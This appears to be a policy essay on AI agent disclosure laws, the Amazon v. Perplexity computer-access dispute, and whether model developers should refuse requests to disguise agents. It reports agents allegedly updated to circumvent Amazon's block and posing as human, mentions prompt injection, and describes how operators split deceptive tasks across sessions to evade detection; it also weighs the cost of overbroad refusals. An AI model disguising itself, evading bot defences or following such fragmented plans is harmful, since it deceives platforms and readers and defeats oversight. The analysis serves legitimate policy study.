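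Most of this objection does not apply to California's law, because the law is limited to bots that sell things or seek votes, and the lighthouse keeper does neither. American courts also give misleading advertising no constitutional protection and are fairly tolerant of laws that require advertisers to state plain facts. The commercial part of California's law therefore has a strong constitutional basis.

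The electoral part is more vulnerable. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets because political speech has especially strong protection. Defenders of the bot law can reply that, unlike the Ohio ban, it does not require anyone to give a name and applies only to people who knowingly deceive voters. A court might still consider the line between deception and ordinary political exaggeration too vague.

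AB 410 would have made enforcement easier by dropping the conditions about intent and purpose, but it would have been harder to defend because the lighthouse keeper would also have needed a label. A narrower reform could keep the commercial and electoral limits and remove only the requirement to prove deception about the content. The newsletter agent would then need to disclose itself even if everything it wrote about the product was true.

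Loss of anonymity is a larger problem under the EU guidelines. Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, but the guidelines add that an agent must disclose who it acts for. This makes sense when an agent negotiates a contract, because the other side needs to know who is bound by it. But it could endanger someone who uses an agent to post criticism of a violent local group. The Commission could limit this requirement to transactions without weakening the duty to say that an agent is AI.

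Enforcement can also threaten the anonymity of people who don't use bots, because someone wrongly accused of running one may have to reveal who they are to clear their name. In court, a prosecutor must prove the accusation, but a platform that fears liability might demand identification from anyone it suspects. California's law reduces this risk by placing no duty on platforms, but AB 410 would have repealed that protection.

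People may also ignore labels if most online content comes to carry one, according to *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI. This is a reason to require labels mainly where readers most need to know who is speaking, such as in product recommendations and election messages.

### The laws applied to four agents

Suppose four operators each run an agent in both California and the EU without disclosing that it is a bot. The first agent recommends newsletter software while posing as a customer, the second replies to voters before an election, the third chats about birdwatching for its owner's amusement, and the fourth buys groceries without writing to anyone.

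| Agent | California's bot law | EU AI Act, Article 50 | FTC rule on fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing commenter | Probably broken | Developer must build in disclosure | Broken |
| Political reply bot | Broken if it knowingly deceives voters | Developer must build in disclosure; operator may have to label posts | Does not apply |
| Hobby account | Does not apply | Developer must build in disclosure | Does not apply |
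| Shopping agent | Does not apply | Probably no duty to disclose | Does not apply |

The marketing commenter is the easiest case, mainly because the operator invented a customer, which the FTC rule prohibits whether or not anyone can prove that an agent posted the comment. If the agent had posted only accurate facts about the product without claiming to have used it, the FTC rule might not apply, and it is doubtful that California's law would. Article 50 would still require the developer to build in disclosure.

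Whether California's law applies to the political bot depends largely on what the bot writes. The law probably applies if the bot pretends to be a local nurse and invents a story about a closed hospital. If the bot gives only sincere arguments for a candidate, a prosecutor would struggle to show deception about the content. The law does not cover a bot that promotes a wealth tax when no vote is scheduled.

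In the EU, a paid campaign firm would have to label the bot's political posts unless it met the conditions for editorial review. A volunteer might avoid this duty by arguing that the activity was purely personal. The guidelines support this argument by exempting individuals who share deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity, but they do not discuss volunteers in an organised campaign.

The owner of the birdwatching agent has no duty under California's law or, as a personal user, under Article 50. But if the owner also built the agent, the Act might treat them as the agent's provider. The personal-use exemption covers only deployers, and the guidelines do not address hobbyists who make agents for themselves. Pursuing someone over a harmless birdwatching account would be excessive, and a forum can deal with it under its own rules.

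Disclosure laws barely apply to the shopping agent because it deals only with the shop's software. If it wrote to a seller to ask about a delivery, Article 50 would require it to be designed to identify itself. Clicking a "buy" button would not trigger that requirement, but GovAI argued, before the Commission issued its guidelines, that Article 50 probably requires labels on agents' web requests and browser actions, including payments, and that developers could add these labels as metadata.

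The Commission took the opposite view. Under its guidelines, developers do not have to mark browser actions that people are not meant to perceive directly. This fits the wording of Article 50, which requires marks on text, images, audio and video. GovAI's argument is stronger as policy than as a reading of the law, especially for likes and shares, which other users can mistake for human opinion. Article 50 probably does not cover likes and shares, although the FTC rule covers some that businesses buy.

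If the shopping agent bought concert tickets and got around the seller's purchase limit, the BOTS Act would apply. Neither that law nor the disclosure laws would help a grocery shop keep the agent out. The shop would have to rely on its terms of use or on laws against unauthorised access to computers, as Amazon did in its case against Perplexity.

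## Computer-access and contract law: Amazon v. Perplexity

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first case in which a US federal appeals court has considered how computer-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The case concerns the Assistant, an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can search Amazon's shop and buy things through a customer's account. Disclosure statutes barely apply to an agent that only clicks buttons, so Amazon relied on laws against unauthorised access to computers. Amazon lost an appeal in August 2026, but the case continues.

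### Amazon's warnings

Amazon gave its version of the dispute in Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a lawyer's letter to Perplexity's chief executive. In November 2024, a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which made it harder for customers to return goods. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies had agreed on terms.

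In early August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent operating in customers' accounts. Kaba accuses Perplexity of hiding the agent by presenting Comet as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to identify the agent, so Amazon added a technical block. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that, according to Kaba, deliberately circumvented the block. Amazon complained again in September, and the letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon sued on 4 November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud.

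These are one side's allegations, and some are stronger than others. Comet uses Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and several Chromium browsers send Chrome's user-agent string so that websites display properly, so the string alone is weak evidence of intent to deceive. The August update would be much better evidence if its purpose was to defeat the block, but the letter doesn't give technical details of the change. The parties also disagreed about Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing that the agent was active, which SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) puts at the centre of the dispute.

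Amazon says it needs to know when an agent is shopping so that it can manage security risks. The letter cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet's agent by hiding instructions in a page or link, a technique called prompt injection. Amazon also complains that the agent may not choose the best price and doesn't offer to add items to an upcoming delivery. Amazon has a commercial motive as well, because it earns tens of billions of dollars from advertisements, which lose their value if no person looks at the page (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

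### Access and authorization

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law, is mainly a criminal statute, but companies can also sue under it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as "protected."

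Access means entering a computer system or part of one, such as a database, and authorization means permission to do so. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a license plate in an official database for money. This broke his department's rules, but the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that database.

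The type of page matters a great deal under earlier decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the court found that copying public profiles is probably not access "without authorization", since anyone may view them. Perplexity argued that the CFAA does not stop companies from visiting public websites, but its agent also worked inside password-protected accounts.

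*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was more helpful to Amazon. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's social media contacts in one place, and it used its members' Facebook accounts with their consent. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that the members' consent was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own permission. In a passage that Kaba quotes, the court added that "technological gamesmanship" would not excuse a company after that point. But it held that breaking a site's terms of use is not, by itself, a violation of the CFAA.

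### The March 2026 injunction

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant during a case. A court grants one only if the claimant is likely to win and likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair. The court must also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest.

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorization after Amazon told it to stop, and had sent private user data to its own servers. Customers had given Perplexity's agent access to their accounts, but Amazon had not authorized that access. The order barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and required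 it to destroy the data they had collected.

This reasoning followed closely from *Power Ventures* if Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, which Perplexity denied. It argued that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction in March while it considered the appeal. Because the order never took effect, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one that "would have" barred the agent.

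At the appeal hearing in June, Perplexity told the judges that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of a law Congress wrote to prevent the digital equivalent of breaking and entering, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026).

### The Ninth Circuit's decision

On 4 August 2026 three judges cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the district court. They found that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay away, but the law firm Shumaker explains that this lack of authorization could matter for the CFAA claim only if Amazon first proved that Perplexity accessed its computers.

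The judges relied on how the Assistant works. When a customer asks for a product, it takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. The customer's browser then communicates with Amazon. As quoted by Cooley, the judges wrote that "Perplexity itself does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers." Power Ventures, by contrast, had used its own systems to cause messages to be sent on Facebook.

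The opinion also draws on the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person or company, and *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". They are right, but this doesn't settle the case. The CFAA can apply to Perplexity because it is a company, and someone who enters a system with a tool has still entered it. The harder question is whether the customer or Perplexity is using the tool.

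There is a reasonable argument that both the customer and Perplexity access Amazon's site. A customer may ask only for a cheap kettle, while instructions from Perplexity's servers determine which pages the browser opens and what it clicks. The judges acknowledged that the agent does more than passively collect data. But if sending instructions to a customer's browser were enough for access, many ordinary products could be at legal risk. For example, a company offering a cloud-based accessibility tool might be "entering" every site where a disabled customer used it. The court's reading avoids this result, but it depends heavily on which computer sends the final request.

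The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. Congress probably did not intend that for people using a shopping assistant.

Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law failed at this stage for much the same reason. SCC Online notes that this law defines access more broadly and also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, but the judges still regarded the customer as responsible. This part of the decision is less convincing because Perplexity's instructions help cause each request, even if the customer starts the process.

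Amazon had offered little evidence of irreparable harm. The judges considered the harm from a worse shopping experience too abstract, reasoning that customers would blame the assistant they had chosen. They also found limited evidence of a security risk. They concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

### What the ruling does not decide

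The judges decided only whether Amazon should get a preliminary injunction. They predicted who would win from the evidence available at the time, and the final result could differ. They wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. In a footnote quoted on McCarthy's page, they added that Amazon can still use its terms of service to control how customers reach the site.

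The ruling also does not make it lawful to disguise an agent. Because the judges found that Perplexity probably did not access Amazon's computers, they did not need to decide whether it had concealed the agent to get around a refusal. Such concealment could still matter in a breach-of-contract claim, or in a CFAA case against someone who did access the computers.

A court could also reach a different answer for a product with a different technical design. Cooley points out that a developer may face more legal risk if it has more control over its agent or if its own servers contact the website. The table applies this reasoning to designs described earlier, but the Ninth Circuit has ruled only on the first.

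| Agent | Which computer contacts the website | What the reasoning suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant, as the court understood it | The customer's | The customer accesses the site |
| OpenClaw on an operator's own computer | The operator's | The operator accesses the site; the developer probably does not |
| ChatGPT Agent in OpenAI's cloud | One in the cloud | The developer may access the site |
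| "Buy with Pro", using Perplexity's accounts | Probably Perplexity's | Perplexity probably accesses the site |

This decision gives little protection to the operator of a disguised agent. Suppose a forum bans someone by name, and that person returns with a new account and an agent running on a home computer. Because that person is the user, a court would probably find that they accessed the forum's computers and then consider whether they were authorized. *Power Ventures* remains in force, so the forum could argue that the ban withdrew permission. The CFAA claim would be much weaker if the forum had only a general rule against bots and never told this person to leave.

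In comments on McCarthy's page, law professor Eric Goldman compares the case with *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 dispute over software that bought concert tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, ticket brokers operated the software, but RMG helped by passing their requests through its own IP addresses. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman suggests that a developer could become responsible if it does enough to help its users, but the court did not specify in the new opinion how much help is enough. Courts may therefore have to examine each agent's design, which would be slow and expensive.

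### The amended complaint

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the decision, according to FindLaw. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless". The court refused the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

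Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers. Perplexity may be able to rebut this.

The allegation matters because the August decision depended heavily on what those servers do. If evidence showed that they contacted Amazon directly, the case would look more like *Power Ventures*, and Amazon could argue more strongly that Perplexity itself had accessed its computers. Evidence that the servers controlled the agent more closely than the judges understood might also help Amazon, though probably less. A contradiction about a minor feature would not affect the decision's main reasoning.

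Constantin describes the new complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Direct contact could also help the contract claim, because a company that uses a website through its own servers is easier to portray as a user bound by the site's terms than one that only supplies software to customers. There appears to be no later ruling in the case.

### Amazon's block on Meta's Muse

Amazon was using contract terms against another agent at the same time. On the evening of 20 September 2026, it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its shop. Customers who sent Muse there saw the popup message "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

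Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would visit its store, that the agent does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and can use stored details without seeing them. The two statements do not fully contradict each other, because a system could store a password without showing it to the language model. Neither statement shows how well Meta protects the stored details.

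Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, argues that Amazon relied on its conditions of use because the CFAA was no longer available and robots.txt had no agent name to block. The point about robots.txt is sound. In November 2025, Amazon had added a rule against ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software uses when it fetches live information (Modern Retail, 2025). Such a rule works only if the software identifies itself, so Amazon must have recognised Muse by other means.

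Manic's claim about the CFAA is too strong. The August ruling concerned an agent that worked through the customer's own computer. If Muse visits shops from Meta's servers, Amazon could argue that the ruling does not apply. Amazon has also made clear that Meta lacks its permission. It may simply have preferred a block because a block works immediately, while a lawsuit can take years. But Meta could change Muse to get past a block, as Amazon says Perplexity did with Comet.

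### Claims based on a contract

The popup says that customers have agreed to Amazon's conditions, which include rules for AI agents. If a customer breaks them, Amazon can close the account or, in theory, sue. It has little reason to sue people who are trying to buy things from it, and it would struggle to show that a single order through an agent had cost it much money.

A claim against the developer faces a different problem because a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Perplexity probably had to accept Amazon's conditions for the accounts it managed in 2024, but it is less clear whether they bind Perplexity when customers use Comet in their own accounts. Amazon could instead argue that Perplexity knowingly led customers to break their agreements, which California law treats as a separate wrong. Amazon's repeated warnings would help show that Perplexity knew about the conditions.

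Disguise could be important evidence in such a case, because a developer that changed its software to defeat a block would struggle to claim it had misunderstood the rules. But Amazon would still have to prove a loss. To win another preliminary injunction, it would also need better evidence of irreparable harm than it gave the Ninth Circuit, even if it sued under contract law instead of hacking law.

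Goldman also sees a danger in relying on contracts. If every site can set its own binding rules about software, people could break an agreement without realising it, and would have to check each site's terms before using an ordinary tool. But Amazon stated its wishes very clearly, and Goldman asks why the law should not support them. A court could distinguish between a developer that has received a direct warning and a shopper who has never read the terms.

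### Copyright and anti-scraping measures

Some copyright owners have made another argument, based on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which bans getting around a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Film studios used it against people who broke the encryption on DVDs. The newer argument is that a CAPTCHA or bot filter is also such a measure, so a scraper that gets past it breaks the law whether or not copying the page was fair use.

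Reddit made this argument in October 2025, when it sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies. It alleged that the scrapers got around Google's defences to collect Reddit posts from search results. Amazon itself faces a DMCA claim from three YouTube creators, who accuse it of scraping millions of videos to train its video model, Nova Reel. Amazon has asked a Seattle court to dismiss the case as "entirely speculative", because the creators have not linked the company to particular datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*.

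A section 1201 claim depends on what the defence does. A robots.txt file lists pages that bots should not visit but does not block them, and in late 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had broken section 1201 by ignoring one. A login page or a CAPTCHA is closer to a lock, because the visitor must do something to get in. A filter that admits every ordinary browser and rejects suspected bots is harder to classify, because it leaves the work open to the public.

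Section 1201 fits scrapers much better than shopping agents or forum bots. Scrapers collect the text, pictures or videos that copyright protects. A shopping agent mainly needs the price and a way to place the order, though it may also pass a bot filter and load protected photographs. An agent that plants a false recommendation may not need the site's content at all. If courts treated evading any bot filter as a Section 1201 violation, they could penalize a harmless shopping agent without addressing what makes the planted recommendation deceptive.

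### The platform's control and the user's choice

Amazon compares agents with food delivery apps, which it says should work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon has a strong case for some control over agents in its store. An online shop must be able to stop fraud, limit the load on its servers and find out which software placed a disputed order. Amazon also bears some of the cost when an agent buys the wrong thing and the customer returns it.

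The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends free speech, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported Perplexity's appeal in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Their concern extended beyond shopping to journalism and research. The Knight Institute explains that journalists and researchers study platforms with browser extensions and other tools that volunteers allow to access their accounts. For example, an extension might record which political advertisements a social network shows a volunteer. If a platform could make this a hacking offence by sending a letter, it could stop research that embarrassed it.

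After the ruling, Jake Karr, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, objected to using computer-crime laws against software that helps people reach their own data automatically (*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). His argument against using a criminal statute is persuasive, but it does not show that Amazon must allow every tool. It is also much weaker when an agent writes to other people, because a customer's freedom to choose a browser does not include a right to mislead forum members about who is speaking.

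Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than its wish to exclude them. Agents could meet that demand by signing their requests, which would reveal nothing new about the customer but would make the agents easy to block. Perplexity therefore has good reason to expect that its agent would lose access to Amazon's store if it identified itself.

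## Should developers refuse or report requests to evade detection?

Amazon could act against Perplexity's agent only after the agent had reached Amazon's store. A model's developer can act earlier, because some operators ask the model to help disguise their agents. The developer can close the operator's account, tell the platform, or train the model to decline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already ban much of the deception that operators use disguised agents for. Only Anthropic directly mentions evading detection, and only for certain products and situations.

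### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules. It prohibits fake personas and accounts that mislead people about "whether they are interacting with a human", and gives "bots that claim to be human" as an example. It also bans circumventing "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Bot detection is a guardrail in the ordinary sense, so this ban probably applies even to a disguised agent that never posts. Another clause prohibits planting content with a false origin for search engines and AI systems to use, as the peptide sellers on Reddit apparently did.

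Consumer-facing agents that communicate directly with outsiders must disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface. A forum comment has no chat session or product interface, so a label on the account would be the nearest equivalent.

Anthropic's guidance on agents is more specific. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids creating or managing multiple accounts "to evade detection or circumvent platform safeguards". The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists "bypassing bot authorizations" among the actions that Anthropic's browser agent cannot take, and *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* adds bypassing CAPTCHAs. None of these rules clearly covers an operator who uses Claude in another product to post from a single account with random delays, so Anthropic would have to rely on its general bans.

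OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". This clearly covers posing as an invented customer on a forum. It is less clear whether it covers a shopping agent that deceives only a shop's software. OpenAI also bans circumventing its own safeguards, but not those of other platforms, and its ban on breaching other people's systems seems aimed mainly at hacking.

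OpenAI's rules for the model itself are more permissive. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, says that by default they should not mislead users or third parties, but explicit instructions can override this. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a company that tells its chatbot, Fred, to deflect questions about whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI wants the model to comply "without trying to police the truth", and notes that a customer who uses the model's output to mislead people may be breaking the usage policies. Fred admits to being a bot, so the example does not show whether a model may deny being one.

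OpenAI explains that spam is difficult to prevent through the model's behaviour because it depends on how people use a text after the model has written it, so the company deals with spam mainly through other measures. This approach makes sense when a model only writes an advertisement, which could go to willing subscribers or to a thousand forums, but less sense when an agent also posts it, because the model then has information about where the text is going.

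Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans claiming that AI-generated content was "created solely by a human" to deceive people. This clause may not cover an agent that never says whether it is an AI, since it makes no such claim. Google also prohibits content that helps people get around "abuse protections", under a heading that includes other companies' services. A CAPTCHA could count as such a protection, but Google's only example is manipulating its model. Google's general terms, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, also ban fake accounts and misleading people into thinking that a human made AI content. Those terms concern abuse of Google's own services, so they would apply to a fake account on YouTube but probably not to one on Reddit.

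| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Named | Probably covered by the ban on deceit | Named, for Google's own services |
| Posing as human | Named | Probably covered by the ban on deceit | Named, for claims about who made the content |
| Breaking another platform's rules | Named | Unclear | Unclear |
| Evading bot detection | Named for multiple accounts and for Claude in Chrome | Not named | Not named |

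### Evidence on whether models refuse

A good test of refusal would give several models pairs of similar requests, one proper and one improper, such as testing the bot detection on the operator's own site and on a stranger's. Researchers would count how often each model helped with each kind. They would need both kinds because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the improper requests but be useless to honest customers. None of the studies of agents described earlier ran such a test.

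The closest result comes from tests by Fayolle and colleagues, in which Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA. The model could tell from the CAPTCHA that bots were not allowed. An instruction to write casually and post at irregular times contains no such sign, so a model that refuses CAPTCHAs might still follow it.

There is also evidence that Claude has helped with disguises, as in the paid influence service and the Malaysian election system. Anthropic found these cases because the operators had got at least some of the help they wanted. The cases show that refusals are unreliable, but not how often Claude fails to refuse.

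In March, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a set of tests that OpenAI has begun using to measure how well its models follow the company's rules. A model with a perfect score might still disguise an agent, because the October 2025 rules let explicit instructions override the default against misleading third parties.

Most agent developers publish little about safety testing. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents it examined, and no published information about outside testing for 23. Developers had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. A business choosing an agent at the end of 2025 would therefore usually have been unable to find out how it responded to requests to evade detection.

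### What each party can see

Suppose a marketing firm wants an agent to pose as a satisfied customer on a forum. The model's input includes the firm's instructions and the pages the agent visits, but it may not show who owns the forum or what the firm has arranged with the owner. The operators of a marketplace such as ClawHub can see which add-on the firm downloads but not how the firm uses it, and the marketplace's security ratings mainly cover risks to the person who installs the add-on. The forum's operators can see only the account and its traffic.

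The firm could also divide the work so that no part looks suspicious. It could ask the model to describe a fictional shop owner, then in a separate session ask for friendly remarks about newsletter software in that character's voice. An ordinary scheduling program could publish the remarks at varied times. Neither prompt would contain an instruction to deceive anyone or mention the delays.

The company that runs the model can recognize the plan more easily than the model can in a single session, because the company can compare all the sessions on one account. If the firm used two companies' models, each company would see only part of the plan. Sharing information would help, as it did when OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator. But sharing more information about customers also reduces their privacy.

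A small detail in a request is weak evidence by itself that the user wants to evade detection. OpenAI found that a scam network had asked its model to remove long dashes, which many readers regard as a sign of AI writing. Plenty of honest writers make the same request because they dislike the dashes or don't want readers to dismiss their work. Refusing every such request would barely hinder scammers, who could delete the dashes themselves. A model should generally treat a style request as an attempt to evade detection only if the user states that purpose or several details point to it.

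A stealth browser can change its fingerprint automatically, without involving the model. Training the model to refuse has no effect on such a product, but the model's developer could still enforce its terms against the company selling the browser. Anthropic's policy applies to businesses that build on Claude and to their customers, and it specifically forbids building tools for deceptive campaigns. Whether a general-purpose stealth browser counts as one of these tools is debatable, since people also use such browsers for testing and price comparison.

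### The case for refusing

The main reason to refuse is that disguised agents deceive people who have not agreed to take part. An operator can accept the risk of losing an account, but cannot consent on behalf of a forum's readers. The readers cannot protect themselves either, because a successful disguise gives them no reason to be suspicious. This argument is much weaker for an agent that only looks up prices, although the shop may still bear some costs.

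Developers have good reason to be stricter about requests that involve many accounts. Someone who lies on a forum without software has to write every post, and eventually gets tired or bored. With an agent, the same person could run hundreds of accounts with little extra effort. Refusing one request to build such a system could prevent thousands of false posts.

Refusing a request can also take a model only a few seconds, far less time than moderators need to clean up afterwards. Because most agents depend on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, similar rules at these three companies would affect a large share of the market.

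But refusals do little harm only if they rarely affect honest users. If one in 50 requests for varied delays came from someone planning to deceive people, a model that refused them all would turn away 49 honest users for every dishonest one. The proportion is unknown, and it probably differs greatly between requests for delays and requests for 200 fake customers.

### The case against refusing

Many legitimate tasks, such as spreading out requests to a server, testing defences and avoiding tracking, use the same techniques as evasion. A model that refused every request containing the words "random delay" would obstruct this work. This is a good reason to refuse fewer requests, but not to help someone who has said they aim to deceive.

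A second objection is that users should be free to choose their own tools. The Ninth Circuit's ruling gives some support to the idea that a shopping agent is the customer's tool. If developers enforced every shop's terms, shops would gain some control over the software on their customers' computers.

Anthropic's ban on circumventing other platforms' terms could apply even to customers who disguise nothing. Amazon's conditions of use prohibit unauthorised agents, so a customer who used Claude to compare kettles there might break Anthropic's rules. The ban would be fairer if it covered only deception and getting around a block or a direct refusal. Platforms could still enforce their other terms themselves.

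Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) go further in *Turing Test on Screen*, arguing that agents need to look human to keep working. Apps make money from attention and advertising, and an efficient agent skips both, so the apps have a commercial reason to block even a harmless one. The paper cites the Doubao Mobile Assistant, a phone agent that tried to carry out tasks across several apps. WeChat and other large platforms responded with widespread account restrictions. Such blocks can also penalise people who use agents because of a disability. The researchers think agents that resemble people could "coexist harmoniously" with platforms and protect their users' freedom.

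Zhu and colleagues are right that platforms do not restrict agents only for their customers' benefit. But it is odd to call an arrangement coexistence when it depends on platforms not knowing that the agents are there. They also want platforms to "distinguish between constructive automation and malicious exploitation". Disguise makes this harder, because a platform cannot treat helpful agents better if it mistakes them for people.

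Their own forecast suggests that disguising agents could also reduce every customer's privacy. They expect an arms race in which platforms may eventually check whether each visit matches the user's past behaviour. Platforms would then need detailed behavioural profiles of all their customers, including those who have never used an agent.

Zhu and colleagues defend their research by arguing that click farms already have secret evasion methods, while defenders need open research to catch up. That is a reasonable argument for studying disguises, but a less convincing one for publishing the means to create them, which the researchers also did. They planned to release some of their materials under a restrictive research licence, but a click farm would have little reason to respect it.

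The last major objection is that operators can switch to an open model, which they can run on their own computers and retrain to comply. How much this matters depends on how many would switch. If 70 out of 100 operators switched after a refusal and the other 30 gave up, refusing would still prevent almost a third of the disguises. There appear to be no figures on how many operators switch, but those whom Anthropic caught had chosen Claude even though open models were available, which suggests that switching has some drawbacks. Refusal probably has the most effect on casual operators. Soerensen, who stopped as soon as another user noticed the agent, might well have accepted a suggestion to label the account.

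### Responses between helping and refusing

A developer could have its model help without conditions or help in a way that discloses the agent. The model could also ask whether the operator has permission, do most of the task but leave out the disguise, or refuse the whole request. In serious cases, the developer could suspend the account or report the operator.

Developers can distinguish many harmless requests from the others by asking whether the feature would still be useful if the site knew it was dealing with an agent. For example, a pause that reduces server load would still be useful, while one meant to make moderators think a person is typing would be pointless.

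| Request | Suggested response | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause between page requests to spare a server | Help | The operator wants to get around a block |
| Test the bot detection on one's own site | Ask about permission, then help | The site belongs to someone who has not agreed |
| Make a personal shopping agent look human | Help with the shopping but not the disguise | The shop admits agents that identify themselves, so disclosure is enough |
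| Post forum comments with random delays | Offer drafts or a labelled account, without the disguise | The comments invent a customer, which calls for refusal |
| Run a network of false personas | Refuse, and suspend the account after review | The network is part of an approved experiment on a closed platform |

#### Sparing a server

Suppose a historian wants to copy a small library's public catalogue and asks a model to add pauses between the program's requests so that it doesn't slow the library's site. The model should help, even if the pauses are random, and could suggest a truthful user-agent string so that the library knows whom to contact if there is a problem. If the historian explains that the library has already blocked the program and the pauses are meant to get it back in, the model should suggest asking the library for a copy instead.

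#### Testing one's own site

Anthropic explicitly allows security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. It states this exemption in the section on compromising computer systems but doesn't repeat it beside the ban on circumventing other platforms' guardrails. The owner's permission should satisfy both rules, but a clearer policy would say so. Owners can give permission only for their own systems, so a shop owner can approve a test of the shop's CAPTCHA but not an attack on the company that supplies it to thousands of other sites.

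The model may have to ask whether the user has permission, which is in some tension with OpenAI's rule that its models should never ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. One good reason for such a rule is that dishonest users can lie, but permission is easier to check than intention. For example, a user could prove control of a site by adding a file that only its owner could put there. Anthropic already lets cybersecurity workers apply for adjusted safeguards. For a small test, the user's answer may be enough, and a false answer would at least be useful evidence if the developer later reviewed the account.

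#### Shopping for the user

A shopping agent deceives few people, but it can usually be useful without a disguise. If the shop presents a CAPTCHA, the agent can stop and let the customer solve it. Anthropic already requires a similar handover at checkout, since it does not let Claude in Chrome make purchases. If the shop blocks the agent entirely, the agent should tell the customer and suggest another shop.

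This is least satisfactory for customers who need the agent because they cannot complete the purchase themselves. A developer could ask shops to admit signed agents that act for disabled customers, which would be better than leaving each customer to find a way to disguise their agent. Shops would have a hard time justifying a refusal.

The model must also tell the customer what it has left out. Otherwise, the customer might wrongly believe that the agent looks human and risk losing an account. OpenAI tells its models to be explicit when they cannot carry out an instruction, and the same rule makes sense when they decline part of one.

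#### Commenting on a forum

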